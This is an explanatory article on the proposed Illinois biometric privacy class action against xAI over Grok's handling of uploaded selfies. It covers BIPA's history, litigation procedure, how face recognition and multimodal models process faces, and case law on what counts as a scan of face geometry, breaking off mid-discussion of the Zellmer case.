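# The Illinois biometric privacy class action against xAI over Grok

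## The lawsuit and the law it relies on

In November 2026 Scott Wilson, who lives in Illinois, sued Elon Musk's company xAI over its AI chatbot, Grok. He alleges that Grok captures scans of users' facial geometry when they upload selfies for it to analyse or edit, and that this breaches the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). BIPA, a 2008 state law, requires companies to give notice and obtain written consent before collecting certain measurements of a person's body. The suit is a proposed class action, meaning that Wilson sues on behalf of a larger group that no court has yet approved as a class. No court has decided whether his allegations are true or whether the alleged conduct would breach BIPA.

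Most of the basic details of the case remain unconfirmed: the court and docket number, the legal entity Wilson named as defendant, his lawyers, the sections of BIPA he invokes, the relief he seeks and any reply from xAI. The wording of the proposed class, which would affect its size, is also unknown. A class of everyone in Illinois who ever uploaded a selfie to Grok would be far larger than a class of people who asked for an edit during one particular year. The sections he invokes matter too, because BIPA has separate rules for collecting, keeping and passing on biometric data, and a plaintiff may rely on only some of them.

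### The earlier suit by Cesar Padilla

Another Illinois resident, Cesar Padilla, brought a similar claim over Grok before Wilson did. Wendy Davis described his class-action complaint in MediaPost's *Grok Sued Over Biometric Privacy* on 12 October 2026. Padilla says that he uploaded selfies to Grok and asked it for various images, including a professional headshot. He alleges that Grok automatically "captured biometrics" from those selfies, and that it collects and retains faceprints without first getting users' written consent. A faceprint, also called a face template, is a set of numbers that software computes from a face to match it with other pictures of the same person. It is so far only an allegation that Grok computes anything of this kind.

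*SpaceXAI's Grok Sued For Breaking Ill. Law With Face Scans*, from Law360, describes a proposed class action in Illinois federal court with very similar claims. The suit alleges illegal collection and storage of biometric data from people who upload photos of their faces to generate edited images. Law360's summary does not name a plaintiff. The case is probably Padilla's, since he too complains of both collection and retention, but the description would also fit Wilson's.

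Padilla's reported example is a request for a new picture, but Wilson's claim also covers photos that users upload for analysis, such as a selfie they ask Grok to comment on. If Grok processes a photo differently when describing a face than when redrawing one, the same legal argument could succeed for one use and fail for the other.

It is not known whether any court has related or consolidated the two cases. Related cases are usually assigned to one judge. Consolidation joins the suits themselves, which the federal rules allow when suits before the court share a question of law or fact. Both steps are common when class actions overlap, because each plaintiff seeks to represent many of the same people and a settlement in one suit can extinguish claims in the other. Unless a judge joins them, each case proceeds on its own complaint. Padilla's account of what he uploaded is not evidence of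 what Wilson uploaded, and a ruling against one would not automatically bind the other.

### Grok and its owner

Grok answers typed questions, interprets users' pictures, and generates or alters images on request. People use it through its own website and app and through X, Musk's social network. Musk folded xAI, the company behind Grok, into his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July, according to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster. News stories about "xAI" and "SpaceXAI" therefore concern the same business.

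The company's name matters in a lawsuit because a plaintiff has to sue a particular legal entity. A complaint from January 2026, before the merger, named X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC. State officials who sued over Grok in November 2026 named SpaceX. A parent company is not automatically liable for what its subsidiary did, so a plaintiff who sues only the parent may have to show that the parent itself collected the data. Courts generally let plaintiffs who name the wrong company correct the mistake early in a case.

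### Suits over sexualised images

Those other complaints belong to a better-known dispute. At the start of 2026 Grok caused an international uproar by producing sexualised images of real people, including underage teenagers, without their consent. In response, a woman suing as Jane Doe filed the January complaint in federal court in San José, California, on the 23rd. Her *Class Action Complaint* (2026) describes Grok as a chatbot that humiliates and exploits women and girls by undressing them in deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images.

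KQED reports that four plaintiffs with similar claims in the San José court want to keep their case in California and their names out of the public record. xAI has asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to move that case to Texas and pause it during related criminal proceedings. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) covers another class action, against xAI and Stability AI, which makes image generators. The plaintiffs allege that people used the two companies' tools to make sexually explicit images of children.

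The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon have also sued SpaceX, according to *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026). Scripps News (2026) summarizes their allegation in its headline, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*.

All of these cases are about pictures that Grok produced. The person in the picture may never have used Grok, because anyone with a photo of her could have uploaded it. Wilson's claim is about users who deliberately uploaded photos of their own faces and may have been happy with the result. On his theory, the breach occurs when Grok captures a scan of the face without the consent that BIPA requires, regardless of what the finished picture looks like or whether Grok produces one.

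This makes the claim easier because Wilson does not have to show that Grok produced anything offensive. But it also makes the claim harder, because a user who uploads a selfie has chosen to hand over the photo and has probably accepted xAI's terms of service. xAI may therefore be able to invoke contract terms against him that it could not easily invoke against a stranger in someone else's upload.

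### Why Illinois passed BIPA

The law behind Wilson's claim grew out of the failure of a payments company, Pay By Touch. The San Francisco company let shoppers pay by pressing a finger to a scanner that linked the fingerprint to a bank account. It had signed up customers in Illinois supermarkets before it went into bankruptcy in late 2007. A bankrupt company can sell its customer records to pay its creditors, and Pay By Touch's records included fingerprints. When the Illinois House considered the bill in 2008, its sponsor there, Kathleen Ryg, cited the Pay By Touch customers who were left wondering what would happen to their data.

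Legislators wrote in the findings at the start of the Act that a person whose fingerprint leaks has no good remedy, because a fingerprint can't be replaced the way a social security number can. They therefore required companies to explain the collection and obtain consent before taking biometric data.

BIPA applies to a closed list of biometric identifiers: retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. It also covers biometric information, meaning information based on one of those identifiers and used to identify an individual. *Illinois Federal Court Dismisses BIPA Suit Against X*, an article on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, sets out both definitions and the rule on consent. Wilson's case depends on the term "scan of face geometry". The Act does not define it further, and its drafters had in mind finger scanners at supermarket tills rather than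 chatbots that edit photographs.

The consent rule protects "a person's or a customer's" biometric data, so the Act also covers people who have no contract with the company. It lets private individuals sue. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held, in a case about a 14-year-old's thumbprint for a Six Flags season pass, that a person can sue over a violation without showing any further injury, such as identity theft or financial loss. For each violation, a winning plaintiff can get $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose.

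Texas has a comparable statute, but only the attorney general can enforce it. The state obtained a $1.4 billion settlement from Meta in 2024, according to Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), which is part of a lawsuit against the company in Illinois. In Illinois, one user with a lawyer can start a case, and the prospect of fixed damages for a whole class gives lawyers a reason to take it. Meta, Google, TikTok and Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, have all paid large sums to settle BIPA class actions, according to MLex, a news service that covers regulation.

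More recently, plaintiffs have sued over AI products. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of BIPA Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026) lists a dozen such cases as of 28 May, none of them against xAI. The defendants include Google, Microsoft, Meta, the music generator Suno and the meeting-transcription company Fireflies.AI, and most of the cases are in the federal court for northern Illinois.

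### From complaint to judgment

A class action begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out the facts he alleges, the law he relies on and the group he wants to represent. He can file it in state or federal court, but a defendant in state court can often move a large class action to federal court, a step called removal. Oberoi reports in *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies of collecting customers’ hands and face* that two customers filed BIPA suits against two makers of food-delivery robots in October 2026, in the state court in Cook County, which includes Chicago. Both companies deny the allegations.

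The defendant will then usually file a motion to dismiss. At this stage the judge accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, but not bare conclusions, and decides only whether those allegations amount to a valid claim. This is difficult for anyone suing over software, because a plaintiff has to describe plausibly what the program does with his face before he has any right to see the company's internal records. In June 2024 a federal court in Illinois dismissed a BIPA suit against X Corp., the company behind the social network X, partly because the plaintiff had not plausibly alleged that its image-matching software scanned facial geometry.

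A dismissal is not always final. In April 2026, a federal judge in Illinois dismissed a proposed class action over photographs of people at Northwestern University's events but allowed the plaintiff to file a more detailed complaint (Berg, 2026, *Northwestern Escapes Event-Photos Biometric Suit, For Now*).

If the claim survives, the parties move to discovery, the compulsory exchange of documents and testimony. This could be the most important stage of a case about Grok, since xAI's engineering records and its staff's sworn evidence would show what the system computes from a face and what the company stores. Some legal questions also wait for discovery. In *Hartman et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a suit over Facebook's Messenger apps, Meta removed the case to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Illinois and sought dismissal, arguing in part that users had agreed to be governed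 by California law. The judge denied the motion but put off that question until the parties had gathered some evidence and argued it again.

Class certification is the court's ruling that a case may proceed on behalf of a class. In federal court, the plaintiff must show that the group is too large for its members to sue one by one, that they share common questions, and that his claim is typical of theirs. He and his lawyers must also be fit to represent the group. When the suit is for money, the common questions must normally outweigh the individual ones. One common question is whether Grok treats every uploaded selfie in the same way. Individual questions include whether a given photo shows the account holder or a friend, and whether the user was in Illinois at the time. Before certification, a judgment binds only the named plaintiff. After certification, it also binds every class member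 who has not opted out, so members can lose claims without knowing they had them.

Either side may ask for summary judgment, which lets the judge decide the case without a trial if the evidence leaves no real dispute about the important facts. Otherwise a jury hears the case, and the losing side can appeal. Very few BIPA class actions have reached trial. The first jury verdict came in 2022, fourteen years after the Act passed, in a case about truck drivers' fingerprints at the railway BNSF.

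Most of the large cases settle instead, and a judge must approve the terms because the settlement binds people who took no part in negotiating it. The process can be slow even when the plaintiffs do well. Users sued Facebook in 2015 over a feature that recognised faces in photos and suggested whom to tag, and a judge did not give the settlement final approval until February 2021.

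## What happens to a face in a photo uploaded to Grok

A selfie reaches Grok as a grid of coloured dots, and any software that uses the picture has to convert the dots' values into other numbers. Face recognition software, like that in a phone that unlocks for its owner, produces numbers that single out one person. A general AI model produces numbers that help it describe the picture or draw a new version, and it handles the face as one object among many. Padilla alleges that Grok collects faceprints, as face recognition software does, but xAI's description of its image generator fits a general model.

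### How face recognition works

Dedicated face recognition software takes five steps. First, a neural network, a program that learns its task from examples, searches the picture for faces and puts a box around each one. The software then locates landmarks such as the centres of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. It uses these points to rotate and resize the picture until the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions, and it crops away most of what surrounds the face. This alignment keeps a tilted head or a distant camera from distorting the result.

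Next, a second neural network converts the cropped face into a list of numbers called a face template. Early systems stored distances between landmarks, such as the gap between the eyes, but no single number in a modern template has such a plain meaning. Developers train the network on a huge number of photos sorted by person, adjusting it until it produces similar templates for photos of the same person and dissimilar ones for photos of different people. *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), a study of AI-generated faces, used a common recognition network that produces 512-number templates.

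Researchers call such a list of numbers an embedding. Neural networks also make embeddings of words, songs and street scenes. A face template is an embedding from a network trained to tell people apart.

In the last step, the system compares two embeddings by computing how similar they are and checking the result against a threshold (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, 2026). A phone compares the face in front of it with its owner's stored template, while a police search may compare one face with millions.

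In a simplified example with three numbers per photo instead of 512, two photos of the same woman give (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0), and a photo of a stranger gives (0, 0.6, 0.8). The similarity of two lists is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, divided by the lengths of both lists. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squares, which is 1 for all three lists here, so the division changes nothing.

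- The woman's two photos: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96
- Her first photo and the stranger's: 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.48

A threshold of 0.7 separates the two cases. If the operator raised it to 0.97, the software would reject the woman's own second photo, an error called a false non-match. At 0.4, it would accept the stranger, which is a false match. Every system trades one error against the other, and the right threshold depends on the network. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which AdaFace, a face recognition network, treats a score of only 0.3021 as a match.

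Dedicated face-matching systems are very accurate with good photos. Sony and colleagues cite US government tests in which the leading system, using visa-style pictures, failed to match 7 in 10,000 pairs of photos of the same person while wrongly matching 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people.

### How a general model handles a selfie

A multimodal model, which accepts pictures as well as text, usually starts by cutting the image into small squares called patches. One version of CLIP, a widely used image model from OpenAI, cuts a 336-by-336-pixel picture into 576 patches, each 14 pixels wide. The model's image encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers called an embedding. It then mixes information between patches, so the embedding for a patch containing an eye also reflects the rest of the face, the hat above it and the room behind it.

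To answer a question about the picture, the model has to pass these embeddings to a language model. In LLaVA, an open model described in *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025), a small connecting layer converts the encoder's output into a form that the language model can process alongside words. The language model then writes its answer piece by piece. These steps are the same for a selfie as for any other photo, and none of them requires the software to detect a face, find its landmarks or align it.

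Editing a photo takes more work because the model has to produce a picture. Many image-editing models use diffusion, in which the model starts from random noise and removes it in stages, guided by the user's instruction and an encoded copy of the original photo. Others treat an image as a sequence of small units called tokens and predict them one after another, much as a chatbot predicts words. In both designs, the new face resembles the original because the encoded photo influences the output throughout the process. The information that preserves the likeness can be spread across hundreds of image patches and mixed with information about clothes and lighting, and the model does not need a single list of numbers to represent the person.

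Developers can add face recognition to a general model. InstantID, a free portrait tool released in 2024, computes an ordinary face template and feeds it to the image generator, along with facial landmarks, to preserve the person's likeness. A company might also run separate face software on uploads for safety reasons, such as blocking edits of children or celebrities. The design of the main model alone therefore doesn't determine how an uploaded selfie is processed.

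### Whether general embeddings can identify people

A general model's embeddings might work as a face template even without added software. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* tested this on dozens of open models. The researchers fed pairs of face photos to the image encoders alone, without training them on the task, and computed cosine similarity, as in the toy example. They set each threshold so that 1% of pairs showing different people would count as matches.

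On Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of web photos, the best encoder was a version of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP. It recognised 96.8% of the pairs that showed the same person. When the two photos were 30 years apart, no encoder recognised more than about 21%. The encoders of SAM, a model built to outline objects, recognised fewer than 6% even on LFW. The training task therefore matters a great deal. CLIP and OpenCLIP learn by matching web pictures with their captions, which often name the people shown, and this probably helps explain why their encoders distinguish faces so well.

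A 1% false match rate is lenient, since a search through 10,000 strangers would produce about 100 wrong matches. Sony and colleagues applied a stricter limit of 0.01%. At that limit, on tightly cropped LFW faces, AdaFace recognised 99.1% of the pairs showing the same person. BLIP-2, the best of the general models they reported, recognised 78.9%, and CLIP recognised 63.5%. On a larger collection covering 50,000 people, AdaFace recognised 99.3% and BLIP-2 recognised 50.2%.

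The same researchers also varied how much of the surroundings each crop included. When the crop included hair, ears and shoulders, OpenCLIP's rate rose from 65.0% to 81.7%, but AdaFace's fell from 99.1% to 77.3%. A general embedding can evidently match two photos partly because of a haircut or a background. Such a match would not show that the model had measured the face, which could matter to a claim about facial geometry.

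General embeddings contain a lot of other information about people. In the 2025 benchmark, simple classifiers trained on the encoders' output predicted a person's gender with up to 99.9% accuracy and ethnicity with up to 95.8%. These traits narrow down who someone might be but don't identify them.

Anyone who holds face embeddings, including a thief who stole them from an AI company, could do little with them without a compatible model or a way to convert between models. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that when researchers made an embedding with one general model and searched for the same person among embeddings from another, the right person ranked first less than 3% of the time. Fitting a mathematical conversion between the two models raised this to as much as 98% for some pairs of models. With false matches limited to 0.1%, though, most pairs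 still recognised under 15% of genuine matches.

### Asking a model whether two faces match

Most chatbot users never see an embedding, so other researchers have tested models by asking them directly about faces. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) gave 27 open models pairs of photos and asked whether both showed the same person, yes or no. They used six standard sets in which half the pairs matched, so guessing would score 50%, and many models did no better. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-7B, averaged 81.1%, while a face recognition network averaged 97.3%. The Qwen model scored 93.3% on the LFW set but only 66.0% on photos taken 30 years apart.

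Öztürk and colleagues instead asked for a score from 0 to 100, which let them set a threshold as a face recognition system would. They reported the equal error rate, the point at which false matches and false non-matches are equally common. A perfect system would score 0%, and guessing would score about 50%. Qwen2-VL-7B, again the best general model, reached 8.5% on the IJB-C photo collection but only 34.4% on another, RFW. They attribute the gap to the number of pictures, since averaging over more of them cancels out errors. IJB-C has an average of 20 photos or video frames for each side of a comparison, while RFW has fewer than four. A person who uploads one selfie is closer to the RFW case.

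FaceLLM, a model trained specifically on faces, did better than the general models on both collections, at 5.1% and 29.5%. All the models in this study were small, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) or fewer, and anyone can download them. The results therefore probably understate what the largest commercial models can do in late 2026.

Evidence on commercial models is thinner. *FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025) tested 28 models on 5,000 multiple-choice questions about faces and found that even OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had considerable room for improvement. But Sony and colleagues found that GPT-4o, when asked a neutral question, correctly judged all 200 pairs they took from LFW, half of which AdaFace had judged wrongly. When they included AdaFace's verdict in the question and asked for an explanation, GPT-4o got only 116 right, because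 it often repeated the verdict.

### Grok's own performance on faces

Sony and colleagues also tested Grok-4, which xAI released in July 2025. They used IJB-S, a collection of difficult images, and picked the pairs on which AdaFace performed worst: 2,000 pairs of the same person with low similarity scores and 2,000 pairs of different people with high ones. The test therefore can't be used to rank Grok against AdaFace, which got every pair of different people wrong because the researchers had selected for those errors.

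Grok-4 correctly accepted 91.3% of the genuine pairs but correctly rejected only 25.9% of the strangers. It therefore answered "same person" for about 83% of all pairs, although only half were genuine. GPT-4o correctly accepted 80.7% of the genuine pairs and rejected 68.3% of the strangers. It declined to judge 221 pairs, while Grok-4 judged them all. Grok-4's overall accuracy was 58.6%, modestly above chance, but the pairs had been chosen to be misleading. On a larger and more ordinary sample, combining Grok's scores with AdaFace's gave no improvement over AdaFace alone.

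Grok-4's explanations may interest a plaintiff more than its accuracy, because they appear to describe facial geometry, with numbers. For one pair, its answer gave the distance between the eyes as 30–35% of the width of the face, and the nasal index, the ratio of the nose's width to its height, as 0.6–0.7. For another, the answer compared the widths of the eye openings and estimated how much forehead was showing.

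The figures in Grok's explanations are weaker evidence than they look, because language models can produce precise figures without measuring anything, just as they can cite books that do not exist. One explanation also cited a similarity score of 0.2374, but the researchers' prompts had supplied scores of this kind. An engineer could test whether Grok's figures track actual measurements of the same photos across many faces. If they did, Grok's internal processing would have to contain something close to those measurements, whether or not it ever produced a face template.

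### How much of a likeness survives editing

An editing tool that changes a person's hair but keeps the face recognisable must carry some information about that face from the original photo to the edited one. In *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026) measured how much of that information remains. They used six editing tools, none of them Grok, to make four changes in a row to each of about 1,070 celebrity photos from two collections, CelebA and CelebSET. The changes were to hair, glasses, hats and the direction of the head. They evaluated about a million images in all.

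To score the likeness, they ran face recognition software on each edited picture and compared the resulting template with templates from other photos of the same celebrity. They took the highest cosine similarity as the score and reported how far it fell below the unedited photo's score, averaged over the four edits.

| Editor | Average fall, CelebA | Average fall, CelebSET |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Kontext Pro | 28.7% | 26.2% |
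| Nano Banana (Google) | 29.9% | 22.3% |
| Bagel-Edit | 30.3% | 30.8% |
| Qwen-Edit | 32.7% | 44.8% |
| SeedEdit 3.0 | not tested | 28.2% |
| FLUX.1 Dev | 89.4% | 83.7% |

The CelebA photos all started with a score above 0.95, so a 30% drop would leave about 0.67. Most of the editors therefore kept much of the likeness through several changes, while FLUX.1 Dev in effect produced a different person.

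*Localize, Don't Beautify* (2026) covers more recent editors and a harder task, previews of cosmetic surgery, where the user wants the face to change. With written instructions alone, likeness scores ranged from 0.761 for OpenAI's GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst to 0.862 for FLUX 3, with Google's Nano Banana 2.1 at 0.842. FLUX 3 scored highest partly because it mostly returned the photo unchanged when the researchers asked for a facelift. A high score can therefore mean either that the editor reproduced the face well or that it didn't make the requested change.

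The same ambiguity affects what these studies show about biometrics. A model that adds a hat may preserve the likeness by doing little more than copying the pixels below the brim, which doesn't require measuring the face. Copying is not enough when the user asks for a new angle, because the model has to infer how the face would look from an angle the camera did not capture. Bagel-Edit's scores fell by more than half on such requests. Nano Banana's fell by only 32% on CelebA and 23% on CelebSET, so it must have represented the shape of the face in some form. Padilla's request for a professional headshot could require this kind of redrawing if the new picture had a different pose.

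Nair and colleagues computed the templates in these experiments with separate recognition software, after the editor had finished. Their scores show that an edited photo still contains enough of a face for someone else to identify it, but not that the editor itself computed a template.

### What xAI has disclosed

xAI described its image generator, Aurora, when it released the tool in December 2024. According to the announcement, Aurora predicts the next token in a mixture of text and image data, learned from billions of examples from the internet, and can directly edit pictures that users provide. That is the token-based design of a general model, with no separate face recognition step in the description. But a product announcement is not a full inventory of the software that handles an upload, and xAI has since released newer image tools under the name Grok Imagine. The system that edited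 Wilson's or Padilla's selfies may differ from the one that xAI described in 2024.

Sony and colleagues sent their test images through xAI's API, the interface for outside software developers. They noted that, under its August 2025 terms, xAI would not train its models on such data unless the customer opted in. Agreeing not to train on a photo does not rule out storing it, and terms for developers do not necessarily apply to people who use the Grok app or X.

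In July 2024, the company introduced a setting for X users, on by default, that allowed it to train Grok on their posts and on their "interactions, inputs and results" with the chatbot. A selfie uploaded for editing is an input in the ordinary sense. The setting shows that the company wanted permission to train on such material, but not that it trained on any particular photo or that the same terms applied in 2026. Whether users consented depends partly on how clearly they were told about the setting.

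Some edited photos remain public regardless of what xAI keeps on its own servers. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) explains that people can prompt Grok publicly in a conversation on X, and that it replies in the same thread. A user who requests an edit this way publishes the result, and anyone who finds it can run face recognition on it.

A proposed class action in California federal court also alleges that xAI uses abusive images produced by Grok to train the chatbot, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. No court has ruled on this allegation, and the suit concerns sexual images rather than ordinary selfies. But if xAI did train on Grok's outputs generally, a user's face could enter the training data through the edited picture, even if xAI had deleted the original upload.

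### What remains inside xAI

It is reasonable to infer from similar systems that Grok converts an uploaded selfie into embeddings that contain information about the face. Some of this information would probably help distinguish one person from another, since encoders trained for other purposes can tell people apart. Inferring that Grok computes a face template would be a much bigger step, because some image tools do this and many do not. A user could not easily tell which kind of tool made a picture by looking at it.

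The software would show whether xAI runs a face detector or a landmark finder on uploads, either to improve edits or to enforce its safety rules, and whether photos sent for analysis and photos sent for editing pass through the same encoder. Engineers' testing records could show whether xAI made face templates during testing. A company that wants its editor to preserve likenesses has to measure them, and the standard method, which Nair and colleagues used, involves computing a template from each face. If xAI ran such tests on users' photos, it would have made templates of those users even if the public version of Grok never makes one.

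Chatbots commonly hold the numbers computed from a picture in temporary memory so that they can answer follow-up questions without processing it again. Those numbers might last for seconds or for much longer, and xAI might keep the original photo after deleting them. Server logs and deletion schedules could confirm or refute Padilla's allegation that Grok retains faceprints. A stored photo would not prove the allegation, because a photo is not a faceprint, although xAI could compute a faceprint from the photo at any time.

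### The claim that every edit extracts biometric data

Early in 2026, during the uproar over Grok's sexualised images, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, *Grok's image processing feature is a mass violation of biometric privacy laws*, relayed a much more sweeping claim from a blog post by Graeme Whiles of Captain Compliance, a privacy software company. Whiles wrote that every deepfake from Grok required "extracting unique biological characteristics from uploaded images". He cited a researcher's count of about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour and concluded that Grok was processing biometric data more than 160,000 times a day.

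The article offers no technical evidence about how Grok handles a face. Its claim about extracting unique characteristics is true in a loose sense, because any image editor has to process the pixels of a face in a photo. But the wording suggests something closer to a face template, and a general model can edit a picture without one. The recitals of European data protection law, which the article also invokes, make a similar distinction. Under them, photographs count as biometric data only when someone processes them by specific technical means that allow a person to be uniquely identified.

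An image editor does not always need to receive the face. *PRIVATEEDIT* (2026) presents a method that masks the face before the photo goes to an outside editing service. The finished pictures had a likeness score of 0.766. When a GPT model received the full, unmasked photo, the score was only 0.389, because the model redrew the face along with the background. Nothing suggests that Grok masks faces in this way, but the experiment shows that a service can edit a portrait without extracting the sitter's features. The low score for the unmasked photo also shows that an editor can receive a whole face and still fail to reproduce it.

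Another problem is that the daily total, an hourly count multiplied by 24, measures finished pictures rather than uploaded photos. One uploaded photo can produce dozens of pictures, and Grok can also generate a picture from a written description with no upload. Even if Grok computed a template from every face it received, the number of templates would depend on how many photos people uploaded and how many faces were in each.

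## Whether that counts as a scan of face geometry

BIPA applies to a short list of body measurements, so software can process a face in a photograph without collecting anything the Act covers. Wilson relies on the list's item for face geometry. Neither the Illinois Supreme Court nor the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state, has decided whether that item includes the numbers a general AI model computes from a selfie.

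### The wording of the Act

Section 10 of BIPA (*740 ILCS 14/10*) defines biometric identifiers to include a "scan of hand or face geometry". The definition excludes photographs, signatures and descriptions of a person's height or eye colour, among other things.

Biometric information is information "based on an individual's biometric identifier used to identify an individual". It does not include information "derived from items or procedures excluded" from the definition of a biometric identifier.

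These definitions leave much room for argument. The Act excludes photographs but does not mention measurements that software takes from a photograph. The words "used to identify an individual" appear in the definition of biometric information but not in that of a biometric identifier. The section also does not define a scan of "geometry".

Federal district (trial) judges have written most of the rulings on these points, and those rulings do not bind other district judges. Federal courts in Illinois must follow the Illinois Supreme Court on the meaning of an Illinois statute. Where that court has not ruled, the Seventh Circuit predicts what it would decide, and federal district courts in Illinois follow that prediction.

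In August 2026, the Seventh Circuit ruled on *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America* (2026), a suit over software that groups photos by face on Samsung's phones and tablets. Judge John Lee, writing for the court, assumed, "without deciding", that BIPA covers face templates. The plaintiffs lost because they had not plausibly alleged that Samsung controlled the data on their devices.

### Scans made from photographs

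Several companies that faced early suits over photo-sorting software argued that the law's exclusion of photographs also covers any data extracted from them. Google made this argument in *Rivera v. Google, Inc* (2017), before Judge Edmond Chang of the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. Lindabeth Rivera, who had no Google Photos account, alleged that a user in Illinois took about eleven photos of her on a phone that automatically uploaded them to the service. She alleged that Google's software then located her face, made a template of its measurements and used the template to find other pictures of her. Joseph Weiss made the same allegation about some 21 photos he had taken of himself.

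Google argued that BIPA covers only scans of a person who is physically present. Chang refused to dismiss the case because he found nothing in BIPA's text about how a company must take the measurements. He pointed out that a fingerprint is still a fingerprint whether it is in ink or in a digital image. He read "biometric identifier" to mean "a set of measurements of a specified physical component" of the body, used to identify a person.

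Later that year Judge Joan Gottschall of the same court agreed with him in *Monroy v. Shutterfly, Inc.* (2017). Alejandro Monroy, a Florida resident who did not use the photo-sharing site Shutterfly, alleged that a user in Chicago had uploaded a picture of him. He said Shutterfly's software extracted a template based on the contours of his face and the distances between his eyes, nose and ears, then asked the uploader for his name. Shutterfly argued that every other item on BIPA's list requires the person's presence. Gottschall responded by citing press reports of people copying fingerprints and irises from photographs. She also noted that a state senator had proposed in 2016 to exclude photographs more fully and limit the Act to in-person scans, but the proposal stalled a day later.

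Neither ruling binds other judges, and neither judge had evidence about the software. Chang ended *Rivera v. Google, Inc* (2018) in December of that year because the plaintiffs lacked the kind of injury that federal courts require. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois noted in a footnote that the parties had agreed to put off the question of whether face templates qualify under the Act.

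Still, judges have rejected the photograph defence so consistently that it would probably help xAI little. When X Corp., then a separate company from xAI, faced a BIPA suit, it did not dispute that software can derive a covered scan from a photograph.

Part of Gottschall's reasoning also hurts plaintiffs, because she read the second exclusion to mean that data from a photograph can be a "biometric identifier" but never "biometric information". If she is right, Wilson can't rely on the biometric information category and must show that Grok's numbers are themselves a scan of face geometry. Chang thought biometric information had a larger role, which was to stop companies from evading the Act by converting an identifier into something else, such as a mathematical representation. Even on his view, though, there must first be a scan to convert.

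### Whether the data must identify someone

Courts could read BIPA to cover every scan of a face, only scans that could be used to identify someone, or only scans that a company actually uses to identify someone. Most judges have chosen the second reading.

Judge Sunil Harjani, also in the Northern District of Illinois, did so in *Martell v. X Corp* (2024). Mark Martell had uploaded a photo of himself to X, which checked it for nudity with PhotoDNA, a Microsoft program. PhotoDNA computes a digital signature of an image, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of other images to find copies. Martell alleged that making a hash from any picture containing a face "necessitates creating a scan of that person's facial geometry".

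Harjani called this a bare conclusion and dismissed the case. He reasoned that the hash might be only a record of the whole photo, and that comparing whole photos does not require facial geometry. He also held that a biometric identifier must be capable of identifying a person, because the word "identifier" implies it and because a company that could not tell whose face it had scanned could not notify that person or ask for consent. He left open the possibility that a hash containing scans of the faces in a picture would qualify, and gave Martell two weeks to file an amended complaint.

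The argument about notice is stronger for a stranger's face than for a selfie, because xAI could ask an account holder for consent before he uploads anything, without recognising his face. Wilson could therefore contest that part of Harjani's reasoning, but this would not answer the argument from the word "identifier".

More recently, the same court dismissed claims that Matthew Hooks had brought against Northwestern University and CloudSpotter Technologies. Hooks sued in August 2025, according to Law360's *Hooks v. CloudSpotter Technologies Inc. et al* (2025). He alleged that the university's photographers captured the biometrics of people at its events and shared them with CloudSpotter's photo-sharing platform, SpotMyPhotos. Bloomberg Law's *Northwestern University Defeats Biometric Suit Over Event Photos* (2026) reports that Judge Georgia Alexakis dismissed the claims on 17 April 2026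 because Hooks had not adequately alleged that the platform collected biometric identifiers or biometric information as BIPA defines them. Berg reports that Alexakis let him replead, so she has not ruled out that the platform collects such data. Her decision is not binding in Wilson's case, but a judge of the same court could find it persuasive.

#### The Ninth Circuit's test

Four days after Harjani's ruling, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, adopted the capability test in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024). The court had evidence that the parties had gathered in discovery. Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends had uploaded photos of him. Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature cropped and aligned each face and converted it into a string of numbers called a face signature. It compared the signature with the stored face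 templates of the uploader's friends who had turned on face recognition, then deleted the signature.

Judge Ryan Nelson wrote that BIPA protects people who have no relationship with the company, but does not cover a face scan that cannot identify anyone. He relied on a US Supreme Court case about a woman who spread toxic chemicals on the door knob of her husband's mistress. The Supreme Court had refused to call the chemicals a "chemical weapon", although they fitted the statutory definition, because the ordinary meaning of the term limited the definition. Nelson limited "biometric identifier" in the same way. He also approved an earlier ruling about Apple's Photos app and drew from it the rule that a company need not use a scan to identify people, since "BIPA applies if it could".

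The court then decided the case on the evidence. A Facebook product manager stated that the numbers in a face signature did not correspond to facial features or the distances between them, that nobody could reverse-engineer the numbers, and that non-users remained anonymous to the company. Zellmer replied that face signatures could predict a person's age and gender. The court answered that these traits only narrow down who the person might be, and that the software had wrongly matched Zellmer to a woman.

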